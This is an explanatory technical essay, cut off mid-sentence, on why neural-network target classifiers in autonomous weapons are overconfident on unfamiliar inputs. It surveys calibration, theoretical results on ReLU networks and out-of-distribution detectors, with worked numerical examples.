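# Overconfidence and out-of-distribution detection in autonomous weapons

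## What it would mean for a weapon to recognise its own limits

Once a person switches on an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. It compares its sensor data with a stored description of a target, called the target profile, and applies force when the two match. The person who activates it therefore does not know exactly which object it will strike, or when and where (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute [SIPRI], *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2020). Some designs do the matching with a neural network, a model with a very large number of adjustable values that developers tune on examples instead of writing rules by hand.

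No training dataset can include everything a weapon might encounter on a battlefield. Its neural network will still produce an answer for objects, weather or damage missing from that data. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar, and call attempts to spot them out-of-distribution detection. The practical question is whether a weapon can recognise these inputs and then hold fire or ask a person.

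Some weapons can already recognise their limits in a crude way. SIPRI describes fail-safes that make a weapon deactivate itself, cancel its mission or self-destruct when it ends up in a situation beyond its programming. These fail-safes are feasible because a person has written down the limits, such as an area, a duration or a list of target types, and software can check a position or a clock against them. A trained network comes with no written description of its limits, and its developers cannot tell from its internal values where its competence stops.

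### From image to label

A target classifier is a trained model that assigns a sensor image or signal to one of a fixed list of object types. Take an invented one, which will serve throughout: a classifier for overhead images with three classes, tank, truck and missile launcher. Its developers collect thousands of aerial photographs, and people label each one. During training the network takes in an image and computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, written *z*. A formula called softmax then turns them into probabilities:

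$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *K* is the number of classes, which is three, and *T* is a scaling constant called the temperature, which equals 1 unless someone changes it. The training procedure takes the probability *p* that the network gave to the human label and computes a penalty, −log *p*, which is small when *p* is close to 1 and grows steeply as *p* approaches 0. It then adjusts the network's values slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. After training, the classifier's answer for a new image is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

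Now the camera passes over a farm tractor, which appeared in none of the training images. Suppose the logits are 2 for tank, 5 for truck and 1 for launcher. Softmax converts these into about 5% for tank, 94% for truck and just under 2% for launcher, so the system reports a truck at 94% confidence.

The three probabilities must add up to one, so the top one can never fall below a third, whatever the image shows. Softmax also responds only to the differences between logits. If we subtract 10 from each, giving −8, −5 and −9, the result is still 94% for truck, even though every score is far lower. The figure also depends on a choice of scale. With *T* set to 2, the original logits give 74% for truck instead of 94%. Bosco (2026), an engineer at the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, explains in the seminar slides *Uncertainty and Out of Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* that the top probability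 is the answer to "which known class wins?" and not to whether the input is familiar.

Adding a fourth class, "none of the above", does not solve the problem, as Rudner and Toner (2024) explain in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A network learns a class from examples, and developers do not have examples that represent everything this class would have to contain. If they add photographs of tractors, buses and combine harvesters, the classifier learns a class for those vehicles, but it may still label a cement mixer as a launcher.

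Could the confidence figure at least serve as an honest estimate of the risk of error? For that it would need calibration, a match between confidence and accuracy. Of all the answers that a calibrated classifier gives at 80% confidence, eight in ten are right. In symbols, with *ŷ* for the classifier's answer and *y* for the truth:

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

A classifier is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy. Rudner and Toner stress that training rewards accurate answers and does not by itself produce calibrated ones, and that a classifier that is well calibrated in the laboratory may not be on data that differ meaningfully from the training set. On object types outside its list of classes, a classifier is always overconfident. For example, the three-class classifier is right on 0% of tractor images, because it has no tractor class, but its confidence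 on each image is at least 33%. Proofs and experiments show that the confidence of real networks on new object types is often very far above this minimum.

Most classifiers are built on the assumption that the inputs they receive in use come from the same distribution as their training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-set assumption. For an image classifier, it means that images and their correct labels occur together as often in the field as they did in the training data, which there is no reason to expect in war.

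### Three kinds of unfamiliarity

The tractor is a new object type. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the term semantic shift for cases like this, where the objects in front of the camera no longer match the set of labels. New objects also change the images, so a detector has at least something in the pixels to find. The system should not assign a label to such an input.

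Sometimes the object is one the system was trained to recognise, and only its appearance has changed. A tank may be covered in snow, missing its turret, seen through an infrared sensor, or seen from a low angle when every training image was taken from directly above. This is called covariate shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines it formally: the distribution of images, *P(X)*, differs between training and use, while the correct label for a given image, *P(Y|X)*, stays the same.

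A good classifier should still answer "tank" when the tank is covered in snow, as Bosco notes, and developers often train on artificially altered images to get it to do so. A detector that raised an alarm over every snow-covered tank would be right that the image was unusual, but it would be of little use to the crew. But if the snow makes the classifier answer "truck", the crew needs an alarm. Whether an input is unfamiliar and whether the classifier gets it wrong are separate questions, so a detector that measures only unfamiliarity is an imperfect guide to error.

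The two shifts can also occur together. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent, one affecting the category of the object and the other affecting everything else about the image. A picture of a tractor in snow can differ from the training images in both ways, and a single score for how unusual it is does not show which shift produced the score.

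In the remaining case, the object is known and looks just as it did in training, but its significance has changed. Suppose soldiers abandon a truck and villagers use it to move their families. The truck looks the same from above, so the system is still correct to label it a truck, but wrong to infer that it is a target. SIPRI gives the example of a house that stops being a military objective once enemy forces no longer use it.

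Tamang and colleagues' definition of semantic shift formally allows for this, since it lets the relation between input and label change while the images keep the same distribution. Their examples are new classes, such as a fox among dogs, but the definition also fits the villagers' truck if *Y* means "legitimate target" rather than "truck". If the image is the same before and after the change, no detector that works only on the image can tell the two cases apart. The missing information has to come from another source, such as a longer period of observation, a report from the ground, or a person who knows the area.

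Some cases are hard to assign to just one of these problems. A burnt-out tank looks different and has probably also stopped mattering as a target. Civilians who walk up to a truck change the scene, but perhaps not the small part of the image that the classifier receives. Users can also reduce the third problem by restricting the weapon to targets such as incoming missiles, which remain military objects throughout their flight. SIPRI describes incoming missiles and warships as military by nature, unlike a bridge, whose status depends on who is using it and for what.

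### Foresight and warning

Debate about autonomous weapons relies heavily on the word "unpredictable", which can mean different things. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) writes that people want military AI to do what they expect, and for intelligible reasons. That requires foresight. The law of armed conflict has a similar requirement, which concerns what a commander can work out before launch.

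Machine learning makes foresight harder, even in systems that don't keep learning in the field. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) identifies two sources of unpredictability in "frozen" systems, whose values no longer change. The training data may poorly represent the range of possible inputs, or the network may have overfitted, following its training examples so closely that its output on other inputs becomes erratic.

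Predictability and the ability to warn of an unfamiliar input are separate properties, and a weapon can have either without the other. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) separates predictability from reliability and observes that a failure can itself be predictable. Suppose testers find that the classifier always mistakes snow-covered tanks for trucks. The system gives no warning when it makes this error, but the commander knows about it and can choose not to use the weapon in winter. Conversely, the system might flag a tractor as unfamiliar and not fire, even though nobody on the project had thought of tractors, so the oversight only causes a delay.

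The tractor classified as a truck with 94% confidence has neither protection. This is an unflagged failure, an error the system makes without warning. How worrying it is depends on how well people can foresee such failures without the system's help. UNIDIR (2021), announcing Holland Michel's later report *Known Unknowns*, is pessimistic. It says that data from the field will not always align with the data used in development, and that the resulting failures are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". If that is right, testing cannot produce a complete list of situations to avoid. Commanders can still limit where and for how long the weapon operates, but beyond that they depend a good deal on the system's warnings.

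### Notice, decide, hold or hand over, judge

Yang and colleagues would like a self-driving car to alert the driver and hand over control when it meets a scene or object unlike anything in its training and cannot decide safely. For a weapon, this would take four steps. The system notices that the input is unfamiliar, decides whether that is reason enough not to proceed, and holds fire or hands the case over, and then a human judges. Each step can fail. If each one worked nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones had worked, the process would end in a correct human judgement of an unfamiliar object, such as a tractor, only about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

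To notice unfamiliar inputs, the system needs a detector score, which is a number it computes for each input to separate familiar from unfamiliar ones, and a threshold at which it raises a flag. It can raise a false alarm by flagging a familiar input, or miss an unfamiliar one by failing to flag it. Suppose the weapon's camera records 1,000 familiar vehicles (tanks, trucks and launchers) and 20 unfamiliar tractors, and the detector flags 50 of the familiar vehicles and 15 of the tractors. The false alarm rate is 5%, the miss rate is 25%, and 50 of the 65 flags are false. A stricter threshold would catch more tractors but also stop the weapon more often over ordinary trucks. No threshold helps with the villagers' truck, because its image is familiar.

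The system must then act on the score. In machine learning, the ability to withhold a prediction is called a reject option, and research on it goes back to 1970. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that, for an input *x*, returns either a prediction *h(x)* or the symbol ∅, which means no answer. The paper distinguishes two grounds for rejection: ambiguity, as with a blurred vehicle that could be a truck or a launcher, each at about 50%, and novelty, where the input is unlike the training data, as with the tractor. A rule that rejects only close calls will reject the blurred vehicle but accept the tractor, because 94% against 5% is not close. People can also cause the decision to go wrong, for instance when a crew tired of false alarms loosens the threshold.

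What happens after a rejection depends on the design. Under abstention the system declines to classify or engage, and that is the end of it. Under deferral it passes the decision to a human. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, write a deferring system as three functions, a model *f*, a human expert *h* and a policy *g* that chooses between them:

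$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } g(x) = 0 \\ h(x) & \text{if } g(x) = 1 \end{cases}$$

Abstaining is harmless when the object is a tractor, but it can leave a ship undefended against a missile. SIPRI finds much of today's autonomy in missile defence, because people are too slow for the task. Deferring to a person is therefore too slow as well, and it needs a working radio link, which an enemy will try to jam, and an operator who is free to look.

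Palomba and colleagues treat the human expert who takes over from the model as a second predictor with its own errors, and their formula doesn't assume that the expert does better than the model. Additional knowledge can make the handover worthwhile, and their framework allows for an expert with richer information than the model receives. An operator who has heard on the radio that villagers are on the road has an advantage over any image classifier, but one who sees the same grainy picture as the model, captioned "truck, 94%", has much less of an advantage. SIPRI also warns of a "moral buffer", in which users transfer responsibility for the consequences to the machine.

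## Why neural networks are confident about things they have never seen

Softmax explains why the target classifier's confidence can't fall below a third, but not why real networks are usually far more confident than that about objects missing from their training data. Part of the reason is the shape of the functions that networks compute. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction, a very common type of network eventually becomes almost certain of some class.

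### How the gaps grow

Each unit in a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes on the result if it is positive or passes on zero if it is not. For any given image, some units are on and the rest are off. As long as that pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies and adds, so each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. A different pattern gives a different formula. Because the network has finitely many units, these patterns divide the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with one formula. This makes the network a piecewise affine function. The convolution and pooling layers of ordinary image classifiers are also piecewise affine.

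Now take an image *x* and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number α, which makes the picture brighter and brighter. In the space of inputs, this traces a straight line away from the origin, the all-black image. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in it never goes outside, so the line cannot leave a region and come back later. Since there are only finitely many regions, it must at some point enter one that it never leaves. From there on a single formula applies, and the logit of class *k* is

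$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where *v<sub>k</sub>* is the row of weights for class *k* in that region and *a<sub>k</sub>* is its constant. The gap between two classes *k* and *l* is then α(*v<sub>k</sub>* − *v<sub>l</sub>*)·*x* plus a fixed amount. The class with the largest value of *v<sub>k</sub>*·*x* pulls away from all the others in proportion to α, and softmax depends only on the gaps.

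Suppose a second photograph of a tractor gives logits of 6 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for launcher. Softmax converts these to 97.6% confidence that it is a tank. If the image already lies in the last region and the constants are zero, doubling the pixel values doubles the logits to 12, 4 and 2, and the confidence rises to 99.96%, even though the object looks no more like a tank than before.

Theorem 3.1 of the paper is the general version. Let the network's logits be *V<sup>r</sup>x* + *a<sup>r</sup>* on each region *r*, and suppose that no matrix *V<sup>r</sup>* has two identical rows. Then for almost every input *x* and every ε > 0, however small, there is a factor α > 0 and a class *k* such that

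$$p_k(\alpha x) \ge 1-\epsilon, \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lim_{\alpha\to\infty} p_k(\alpha x) = 1.$$

The condition about rows rules out the case in which two classes have the same weights, because the gap between their scores would then never grow. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it. The word "almost" allows for the rare directions in which two classes tie for the fastest growth.

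Raising the temperature *T* reduces confidence on any single image, but it doesn't solve the problem because it only divides every gap between logits by *T*. With *T* set to 2, the logits 12, 4 and 2 act like 6, 2 and 1, and the confidence falls back to 97.6%. Doubling the input once more returns it to 99.96%.

Rejecting low-confidence inputs also fails, because for any threshold below 100%, some value of α raises the classifier's confidence above it. Comparing the answers of several ReLU networks does not avoid the problem either. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) shows that the usual uncertainty measures also settle at fixed values far from the data.

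Some classifiers do lose confidence with distance. A radial-basis-function (RBF) network computes each logit from the distances between the new input and the stored training examples *x<sub>l</sub>*:

$$z_k(x) = \sum_{l} w_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l\rVert^2}$$

Every term shrinks towards zero as the input moves away from the examples. All the logits therefore approach zero, and softmax gives each of the *K* classes about 1/*K*. Hein and colleagues calculate how far is far enough. Let *r* be the distance to the nearest training example, and let *A* be the largest total difference in weights between any two classes. Each probability is within ε of 1/*K* once

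$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\!\left(\frac{A}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}\right)$$

For three classes with *A* = 10, γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, a distance of about 2.4 is enough to keep each class's probability between 32.3% and 34.3%. Hein and colleagues say that achieving something similar with a class of neural networks is a very important open problem.

### Images cannot get infinitely bright

Hein and colleagues concede that their theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixels have a maximum value and an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. To see how much this matters, they generated images of random noise and searched for the smallest scaling factor α at which a network reached 99.9% confidence. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as truck, ship and dog, the median α over 10,000 trials was 8.1. Scaling pushed most of the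 images outside the permitted pixel range, but when the researchers forced the values back into it, the network still had more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of the images.

Valid images can therefore produce baseless confidence, but these ones were deliberately constructed. Some experimental evidence on ordinary photographs that differ from the training data is more encouraging. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues tested networks trained on eight datasets with inputs increasingly different from the training data, such as photographs with added noise. As the difference grew, the predictions tended to drift towards one constant answer, often close to the best answer a network could give without looking at the input. For a classifier, that answer is the frequency of each label in the training data. If half the training images showed trucks,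 the target classifier's answer would drift towards 50% for truck.

Kang and colleagues explain this by the size of the signals inside the network. Unusual inputs match the weights of the later layers less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer and the network's constants end up determining the output. Multiplying an image's pixel values by a huge factor makes the signal grow instead, which is why both findings can be true. The drift is a tendency with exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool the network. The study also concentrates on covariate shift, where a familiar object appears in unfamiliar conditions, such as a tank in snow. It is weaker evidence about objects the network was not trained to recognize, such as tractors.

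This drift toward a constant answer can be useful. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward for each possible answer, with +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With three equally common classes, a blind guess earns about −2.3 on average, so abstaining is the best choice when the network knows nothing about the input. A network that falls back on its constant answer therefore abstains, and the researchers report surprisingly good results.

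Network designs have also changed since 2018, and many current image models contain layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network for each input. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied networks that predict a number instead of a class. They proved that, for infinitely wide networks, a single layer normalisation step keeps the expected output within a fixed bound at any distance from the training data. In their small experiments with ordinary networks, the outputs levelled off outside the data when the network had this step, and otherwise continued the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line. This removes the runaway growth behind Hein and colleagues' theorem, but a classifier can still give high confidence far from its training data. Logits of 6, 2 and 1 are well within any reasonable bound, and they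 already give 97.6% for tank.

### Measured confidence, and training to lower it

Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on real photographs. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained in the ordinary way, averaged 94.9% confidence on new images of its own ten classes and 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, which fit none of those classes. The lowest possible confidence with ten classes is 10%. A network trained on handwritten digits averaged 82.1% confidence on handwritten letters.

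Confidence was generally lower on unfamiliar images, but too many of their scores overlapped with those of familiar images. A common measure of this overlap is FPR95, the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector mistakes for familiar ones when its threshold lets 95% of familiar inputs pass. With confidence as the detector score, the CIFAR-10 network missed 78.3% of the house-number images.

The researchers' remedy is to show the network noise during training and penalise it for being confident. Half of each training batch consists of normal labelled images. The other half consists of noise, made by shuffling the pixels of training images or choosing pixel values at random, and then blurring the result. In the simpler version, the network gets a penalty for its highest class probability on each noise image. The stronger version, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), first searches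 for the small change to the noise that raises confidence the most, and then applies the penalty there:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{Z}\Big[\max_{\lVert u-Z\rVert_\infty\le 0.3}\ \max_{k}\ \log p_k(u)\Big]$$

The first term is the usual training penalty. In the second, *Z* is a noise image, *u* is a version of *Z* with no pixel changed by more than 0.3, and λ sets the weight of the new penalty. Without the search over *u*, the CIFAR-10 network learned to give low confidence on plain noise, but it still averaged 98.5% confidence on noise that the researchers had altered to raise its confidence.

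The table gives the results of Hein and colleagues for the CIFAR-10 network, with ordinary training and with ACET.

| Images shown | Confidence, ordinary | Confidence, ACET | Missed (FPR95), ordinary | Missed (FPR95), ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% | 78.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.4% | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.7% |
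| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 81.8% | 0.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 11.2% | 100.0% | 0.8% |

The improvement on house numbers did not make the network less accurate on its own classes, where its error rate hardly changed (8.87% before and 8.44% after). There was no improvement on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar small photographs in a hundred other classes, including tractors. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce when the unfamiliar images resemble the training images in structure. This is a problem for a target classifier, because a tractor in a field looks much more like a truck in a field than like noise or a house number.

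The theorem also holds for networks trained with ACET. The median factor needed to push the CIFAR-10 network to 99.9% confidence on noise rose from 8.1 to 45.3, but the network still reached that confidence.

### An extra class that grows faster

Developers lack representative examples for a "none of the above" class, and the theorem implies a second problem with such a class. Along any line away from the training data, the network eventually predicts the class whose logit grows fastest, and nothing ensures that this will be "none" rather than "tank".

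Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, a paper that first appeared in 2023, solve this second problem by changing the formula for the extra class. The last layer of a classifier normally computes each logit as a weighted sum of features, the values *G(x)* that the earlier layers extract from the image. For the extra class, Rashid and colleagues square each feature first and allow only positive weights:

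$$z_{K+1}(x) = w_{K+1}\cdot G(x)^2 + b_{K+1}, \qquad w_{K+1} > 0$$

A squared term eventually outgrows any linear one. For example, a classifier might have a single feature *g*, a tank logit of 3*g*, and a "none" logit of 0.5*g*² − 4. At *g* = 2 the logits are 6 and −2, so the classifier outputs "tank". At *g* = 10 they are 30 and 46, so it outputs "none".

This gives two guarantees. For any network that uses the extra class, confidence in an original class can never approach 100% as the input moves infinitely far away. For ReLU networks, under a condition like the one in Hein and colleagues' theorem, the classifier eventually labels the input "none" as it moves away in almost every direction. Both results describe behavior in the limit and do not specify a distance at which the protection begins.

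The experimental results agreed with the proofs. Rashid and colleagues used random images multiplied by 10,000 to test networks trained on five datasets. At the FPR95 threshold, the standard networks missed between 99.4% and 100% of these inputs, and networks with the squared class missed none. Networks with an ordinary "none" class missed between 0% and 80%, depending on the dataset, and their results varied widely between training runs.

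The squaring made much less difference with realistic images. A standard CIFAR-10 network missed 58.8% of CIFAR-100 photographs. The squared class reduced this to 27.3%, and the ordinary "none" class reduced it to 26.5%. Both methods used 300,000 assorted images as training examples of "none", so the examples probably account for most of the gain on real photographs, while the squaring protects against inputs that no camera would produce. The examples did not help in the reverse test, where a network trained on CIFAR-100 missed 80.5% of CIFAR-10 images with the squared class and 79.2% without any extra class.

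### Overconfidence on familiar images

A network can also be overconfident about ordinary trucks and tanks that look just like its training data. This fault has different causes and is much easier to correct.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made the fault widely known. They measured it with the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts a classifier's answers into *M* bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin *B<sub>m</sub>* weighted by its share of the *n* answers:

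$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

If a classifier is 90% confident in 60 of its 100 answers and gets 80% of them right, and is 70% confident in the other 40 and gets 65% of them right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8 percentage points.

Research from 2005 had found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues found calibration errors of 4 to 10 points on most of their datasets, and 16.5 points for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. Calibration tended to be worse in deeper and wider networks, and in those trained with batch normalisation (which rescales internal values during training) or with little weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They offered a plausible explanation but did not claim to have proved the cause. Once a network labels nearly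 all its training images correctly, it can still reduce its penalty, −log *p*, by raising its confidence on them. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

Their correction, temperature scaling, divides all of the finished network's logits by one positive number, *T*, chosen to give the best probabilities on a set of labelled images kept out of training. This never changes which logit is largest, so the answers and the accuracy stay the same. On the 110-layer network, it reduced the ECE from 16.5 points to 1.3. But the method assumes that the images in use come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. A temperature chosen on images of tanks, trucks and launchers will also change the network's confidence on a tractor, even though no images of tractors were used to choose it.

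By 2025, some leading vision models were underconfident on familiar images. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports this for three recent designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, tested on ImageNet, a set of web photographs in a thousand classes. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4 points, while an older and less accurate vision transformer had an ECE of only 3.8. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6, but it made EVA's calibration worse on severely corrupted images.

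This change has not reached every kind of model. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) found that seven models that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from images were overconfident, especially where their confidence was highest, and that longer training did not help. Models that answer questions about images can also state their confidence in words. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that most of them overstated it, though OpenAI's o3 was better calibrated. *VL-Calibration* (2026) sorted one such model's confident mistakes by cause and found that the largest group came from details that the model had misperceived or that were not in the image.

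Adapting a large model to a particular job can also worsen its calibration. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions, can classify images from a list of class names without further training, and it is fairly well calibrated when used this way. Developers often tune it on examples of the classes they care about. According to *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), the tuned model is underconfident on those classes and overconfident on new ones. *M-PFT* (2026) also reports overconfidence on new classes. These classes are an easier test than the tractor, because the correct name is on the list. Adapting CLIP to each image as it arrives can also harm calibration. In *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026), one such method raised average accuracy on four altered versions of ImageNet from 57% to 63%, but the ECE rose from 5 points to 28.

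Hekler and colleagues saw something similar when they adapted ImageNet models to four medical datasets, the smallest of which had 780 ultrasound images. Calibration error again rose with classification error, even for ConvNeXt and BEiT. The researchers conclude that the models were well calibrated on altered ImageNet photographs because they had been trained on vast amounts of similar data, not because of their design. Adapting a public model to a small collection of military images is closer to the medical case, so developers cannot assume that the calibration measured on web photographs will carry over.

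## Detectors that score how unfamiliar an input is

Calibration can make the target classifier's confidence match its accuracy on tanks, trucks and launchers, but that confidence still doesn't measure how familiar an image is. Developers therefore add a detector, which flags an image if its score *s(x)* falls below a threshold. Most detectors work on a finished classifier without retraining it, using either its logits or its features *G(x)*, the values in the last layer before the logits.

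### Scores from the logits

The simplest detector score is the confidence itself, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016:

$$s_{\text{conf}}(x) = \max_i\, p_i(x)$$

It is still hard to beat by much on standard tests, according to Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. The detector catches images for which the classifier gives two or more classes similar probabilities, but it misses the second tractor photograph, whose logits of 6, 2 and 1 gave tank a probability of 97.6%.

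The energy score, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses something that softmax discards, the overall level of the logits:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = T \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}$$

If *T* = 1 and a photograph of a real tank gives logits of 9, 2 and 1, its energy score is log(*e*⁹ + *e*² + *e*¹) = 9.00. The tractor's score is log(*e*⁶ + *e*² + *e*¹) = 6.02. A threshold of 7 therefore passes the tank and flags the tractor, although their confidence figures are almost the same, at 99.9% and 97.6%.

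The logarithm of the confidence equals the top logit minus the energy score, so the confidence does not depend on the overall level of the logits. The training penalty depends only on the confidence in the right label, so it does not force the network to give familiar images high logits. Networks often do so anyway, and the energy score relies on this.

The score can fail in both directions. A snow-covered tank with logits of 5.5, 2 and 1 scores 5.54, so the threshold of 7 flags it as unfamiliar even though the classifier identifies it correctly. The tractor with doubled pixel values (logits 12, 4 and 2) scores 12.00 and looks more familiar than the real tank, because logits keep growing far from the training data.

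Logit scores also work poorly on ordinary photographs. Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of its classes, and a classifier rightly gives no single label high confidence. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with images of new classes, the logit scores reached an AUROC of only about 60%. On a set of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, the scores did about as well as guessing, because the networks labelled the stripes with as much confidence as familiar objects. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, logit scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average at the FPR95 threshold.

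### Distance in feature space

Instead of looking at the logits, a detector can compare the features of a new image with those of the training images. The Mahalanobis detector, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018, starts by running the training images through the network and recording their features. It then computes the average feature vector μ<sub>c</sub> for each class *c*, and a matrix Σ that describes how much the features vary and which of them vary together. The score of a new image is its distance to the nearest class average, with a minus sign so that familiar images score high:

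$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_{c}\,(G(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(G(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar images vary little. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image 4 units from the tank average along the first feature has a squared distance of (4/2)² = 4. An image only 2 units away along the second has a squared distance of (2/0.5)² = 16, so the detector treats it as more unfamiliar.

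This method describes every class as a single cloud of the same shape. A nearest-neighbour detector drops that assumption and keeps the feature vectors of the training images themselves. Its score is minus the distance to the *k*-th closest of them, *g*<sub>(k)</sub>:

$$s_{\text{NN}}(x) = -\lVert G(x) - g_{(k)} \rVert$$

If the tanks in the training data form two clusters, say one in desert paint and one in green, a nearest-neighbour detector can flag an image that falls in the empty space between them. The Mahalanobis detector would rate the same image as highly typical because it lies close to the average. However, the nearest-neighbour detector's stored features take up memory, and searching them takes time. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) benchmarked some 40 detection methods in *OpenOOD v1.5* and found that nearest-neighbour search could slow a classifier by orders of magnitude, while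 using the classifier's own confidence added almost no time. They also warn that attackers can exploit stored features to learn about the training data, a concern for any weapon that an enemy might capture.

It is hard to know which features to include in either distance. A network has hundreds of features or more, and only a few may separate tractors from trucks, while variation in the others hides the difference. Li and colleagues measured the effect by restricting the Mahalanobis detector to the directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images. Its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the directions that helped with one set made detection worse on others.

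### A harvester with the features of a tank

Suppose the classifier has learned to recognise tanks by their tracks and a long tube, because that was enough to tell them from trucks and launchers. A combine harvester on tracks, with its unloading pipe swung out, has both. In the extreme case the network computes exactly the same features for the harvester as for a real tank. The logits are then also the same, 9, 2 and 1, and so are the confidence of 99.9%, the energy score of 9.00 and the distances to the training images. The threshold of 7 that caught the tractor passes the harvester. Any threshold high enough to flag the harvester would flag the tank too, and no other formula applied to these features would help:

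$$G(x_{\text{harvester}}) = G(x_{\text{tank}}) \;\Rightarrow\; s(x_{\text{harvester}}) = s(x_{\text{tank}})$$

This is called feature collapse. The network gives visibly different inputs the same features because the difference didn't help to distinguish the classes it was trained on. Li and colleagues came close to this with real images. They trained a small network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

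Larger networks trained on more varied data have richer features, so collapse should be rarer. To measure how much remains, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. Even with features from the largest version of DINOv2, a model Meta trained on a huge collection of unlabeled images, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on a demanding set of new classes. They call this error irreducible, which is a little strong, since a more flexible classifier might separate some of the remaining images.

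Once feature collapse has given the harvester and the tank the same features, no score computed from those features can tell them apart. The two images still differ in their pixels, so another network's features may distinguish them.

### Density from generative models

A detector can use a generative model trained only on familiar images instead of the classifier's features. The model estimates a density *p(x)*, roughly how probable each image is, and the detector flags images with a low log *p(x)*.

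However, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues reported in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that such models can rate unfamiliar images as more likely than the images they were trained on. Salehi and colleagues describe the same fault in auto-regressive models, which build an image one pixel at a time, and attribute the models' weak detection results to it.

Part of the explanation is that the most probable image need not look like a typical one. In a model of images with 1,000 independent pixels, where each pixel follows a bell curve around mid-grey with a standard deviation of 1, the image with the highest density is plain grey, because every pixel has its most probable value. Yet an image drawn from this model will practically never be plain grey. Its squared distance from grey will be about 1,000, so its log density will be about 500 lower than that of the grey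 image. A detector based on density would therefore accept the grey image. Researchers have tried to measure how typical an image is instead, but Li and colleagues object that different definitions of typicality can give very different results and that choosing among them can be arbitrary.

Their main objection would hold even for a perfect density model. By Bayes' rule, if π is the share of unfamiliar inputs, the odds that an image is unfamiliar are

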